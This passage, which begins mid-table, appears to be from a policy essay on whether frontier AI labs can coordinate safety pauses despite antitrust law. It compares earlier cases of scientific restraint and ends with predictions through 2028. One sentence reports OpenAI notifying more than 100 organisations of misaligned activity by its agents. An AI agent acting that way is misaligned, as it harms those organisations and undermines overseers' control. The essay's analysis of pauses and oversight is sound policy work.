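| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test can still stop another lab's work |
| They promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat the promise as illegal per se |
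| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Largely removed |

The law discourages the measures that would make a pause last. Rivals trust one another more if they make firm promises, notify each other of problems, allow inspections and punish cheats, but each of these would help prove in court that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in an AI case, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

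#### What the government could permit

The government could reduce this uncertainty without changing the law. Federal guidelines from 2000 explained how competitors could collaborate, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the very end of its term, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on possible replacements, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

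Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter from the federal government would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

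Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let the labs talk but would not obviously let them agree on how slowly to work. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

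Competition law does not excuse the labs from taking safety measures that require no agreement between them. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Labs already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). They are also free to ask for a law requiring every lab to slow down, which would solve most of the problem.

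### How much the earlier cases can prove

The list of conditions came from nine episodes, two of which, nanotechnology and mirror bacteria, have not yet tested anyone's restraint. The other seven come from only four fields and involve some of the same people. Six conditions that a case can either meet or fail allow 64 combinations, so seven cases can't show which conditions matter, let alone how they interact.

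The cases are also famous, so they may leave out the quieter kind of restraint that Maas described. But Maas, writing on Verfassungsblog, identified features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long, uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He found these weaker or absent in AI. The first is now clearly absent, since revenue from each generation of models helps fund the next.

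The two fields are also funded differently. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, while AI labs get their money from investors and customers. Some investors and customers may value caution, but no single one can penalize Anthropic the way the NIH penalized Martin Cline by cutting his grant funding.

The most important difference may be that AI can speed up its own development. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lab that stopped for seven months, as the biologists did, would fall behind a rival by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If AI's help with research cut the doubling time to two months, the factor would be about 11. A delay that a lab could accept this year may therefore be unacceptable next year, and an assurance game could turn into a prisoner's dilemma even if the labs'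 motives stayed the same.

Faster progress probably also makes racing more dangerous, which gives the labs a stronger reason to limit their pace. None of the earlier cases shows which effect would be stronger, because the technology in those cases did little to improve itself.

### Where AI may be easier to restrain

In some respects, limits are harder to enforce in biology than in frontier AI. Embryo editing is cheap enough that a government would have to monitor many laboratories, whereas training a frontier model takes so many chips that few organisations could attempt it secretly. Secret training will become easier if researchers find ways to train equally dangerous models with much less computing power.

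A government can also recall an AI model, which would have been impossible with an escaped bacterium. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days, as Parekh recounts. But a recall works only while the model runs on computers its owner controls, so it wouldn't stop anyone from using a stolen copy.

Harmless accidents can also persuade executives and governments that the danger is real before anything irreversible happens. The biologists of 1974 had no accident with recombinant DNA to learn from, but by late October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack.

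Finally, an AI lab that stops training can keep selling its existing models. Fouchier and Kawaoka had no comparable income from the experiments they paused. A lab can afford a short stop because its revenue will fall only if the stop lasts long enough for rivals to release a clearly better model.

### Three predictions

These considerations lead to three predictions through the end of 2028. They are judgments, and each could be wrong.

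When a frontier lab's models next cause a serious incident that becomes public, the lab will probably stop some of its work, set its own conditions for restarting, and resume most of the work within three months. It would count against this prediction if the lab carried on training as before, or if it waited for an outside body to clear it to resume.

A leading lab is unlikely to stop training more capable models for six months or more while its main rivals continue, unless a government forces it to or it runs out of money or chips. Anthropic would be a counterexample if it extended its current delay from January to June 2027.

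Restraint across the whole frontier will last more than a year only if outsiders can verify it or a law requires it. If the leading labs all worked well below full speed for a year because of an informal understanding, that would be evidence against this prediction. Without verification, though, this might go unnoticed, so a fair test may have to wait until the labs open their records. If labs evaded a law, that would show that passing one is not enough, but it would not refute the prediction, which is only that a law or verification is necessary.

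### The case that 2026 already broke the pattern

Parekh describes the lab leaders' September 2026 agreement as the industry's first self-imposed brake. The following months gave this view more support. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in late September over safety concerns. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although no particular incident had prompted the delay and no rival had promised to match it. Neither the list of conditions nor the first prediction, which covers only pauses after incidents, gives much reason to expect such a delay from companies with so much money at stake.

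Parrack offers a reason to think such restraint might last. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab that works more slowly and avoids these setbacks may finish no later than one that rushes. If so, each lab would have a selfish reason to slow down, and would not need to trust its rivals.

This is the best argument against the second prediction, but it probably justifies only a modest slowdown. The first few weeks of extra security work may prevent an expensive failure, but the thirtieth week is much less likely to save more than it costs. A lab also has less reason to prevent accidents that would mostly harm other people.

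The stops of 2026 have so far been partial, and none has lasted as long as the seven months the biologists waited. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If it decides they are not, and is still waiting in the summer while OpenAI and Google train their next models, the second prediction will have failed.
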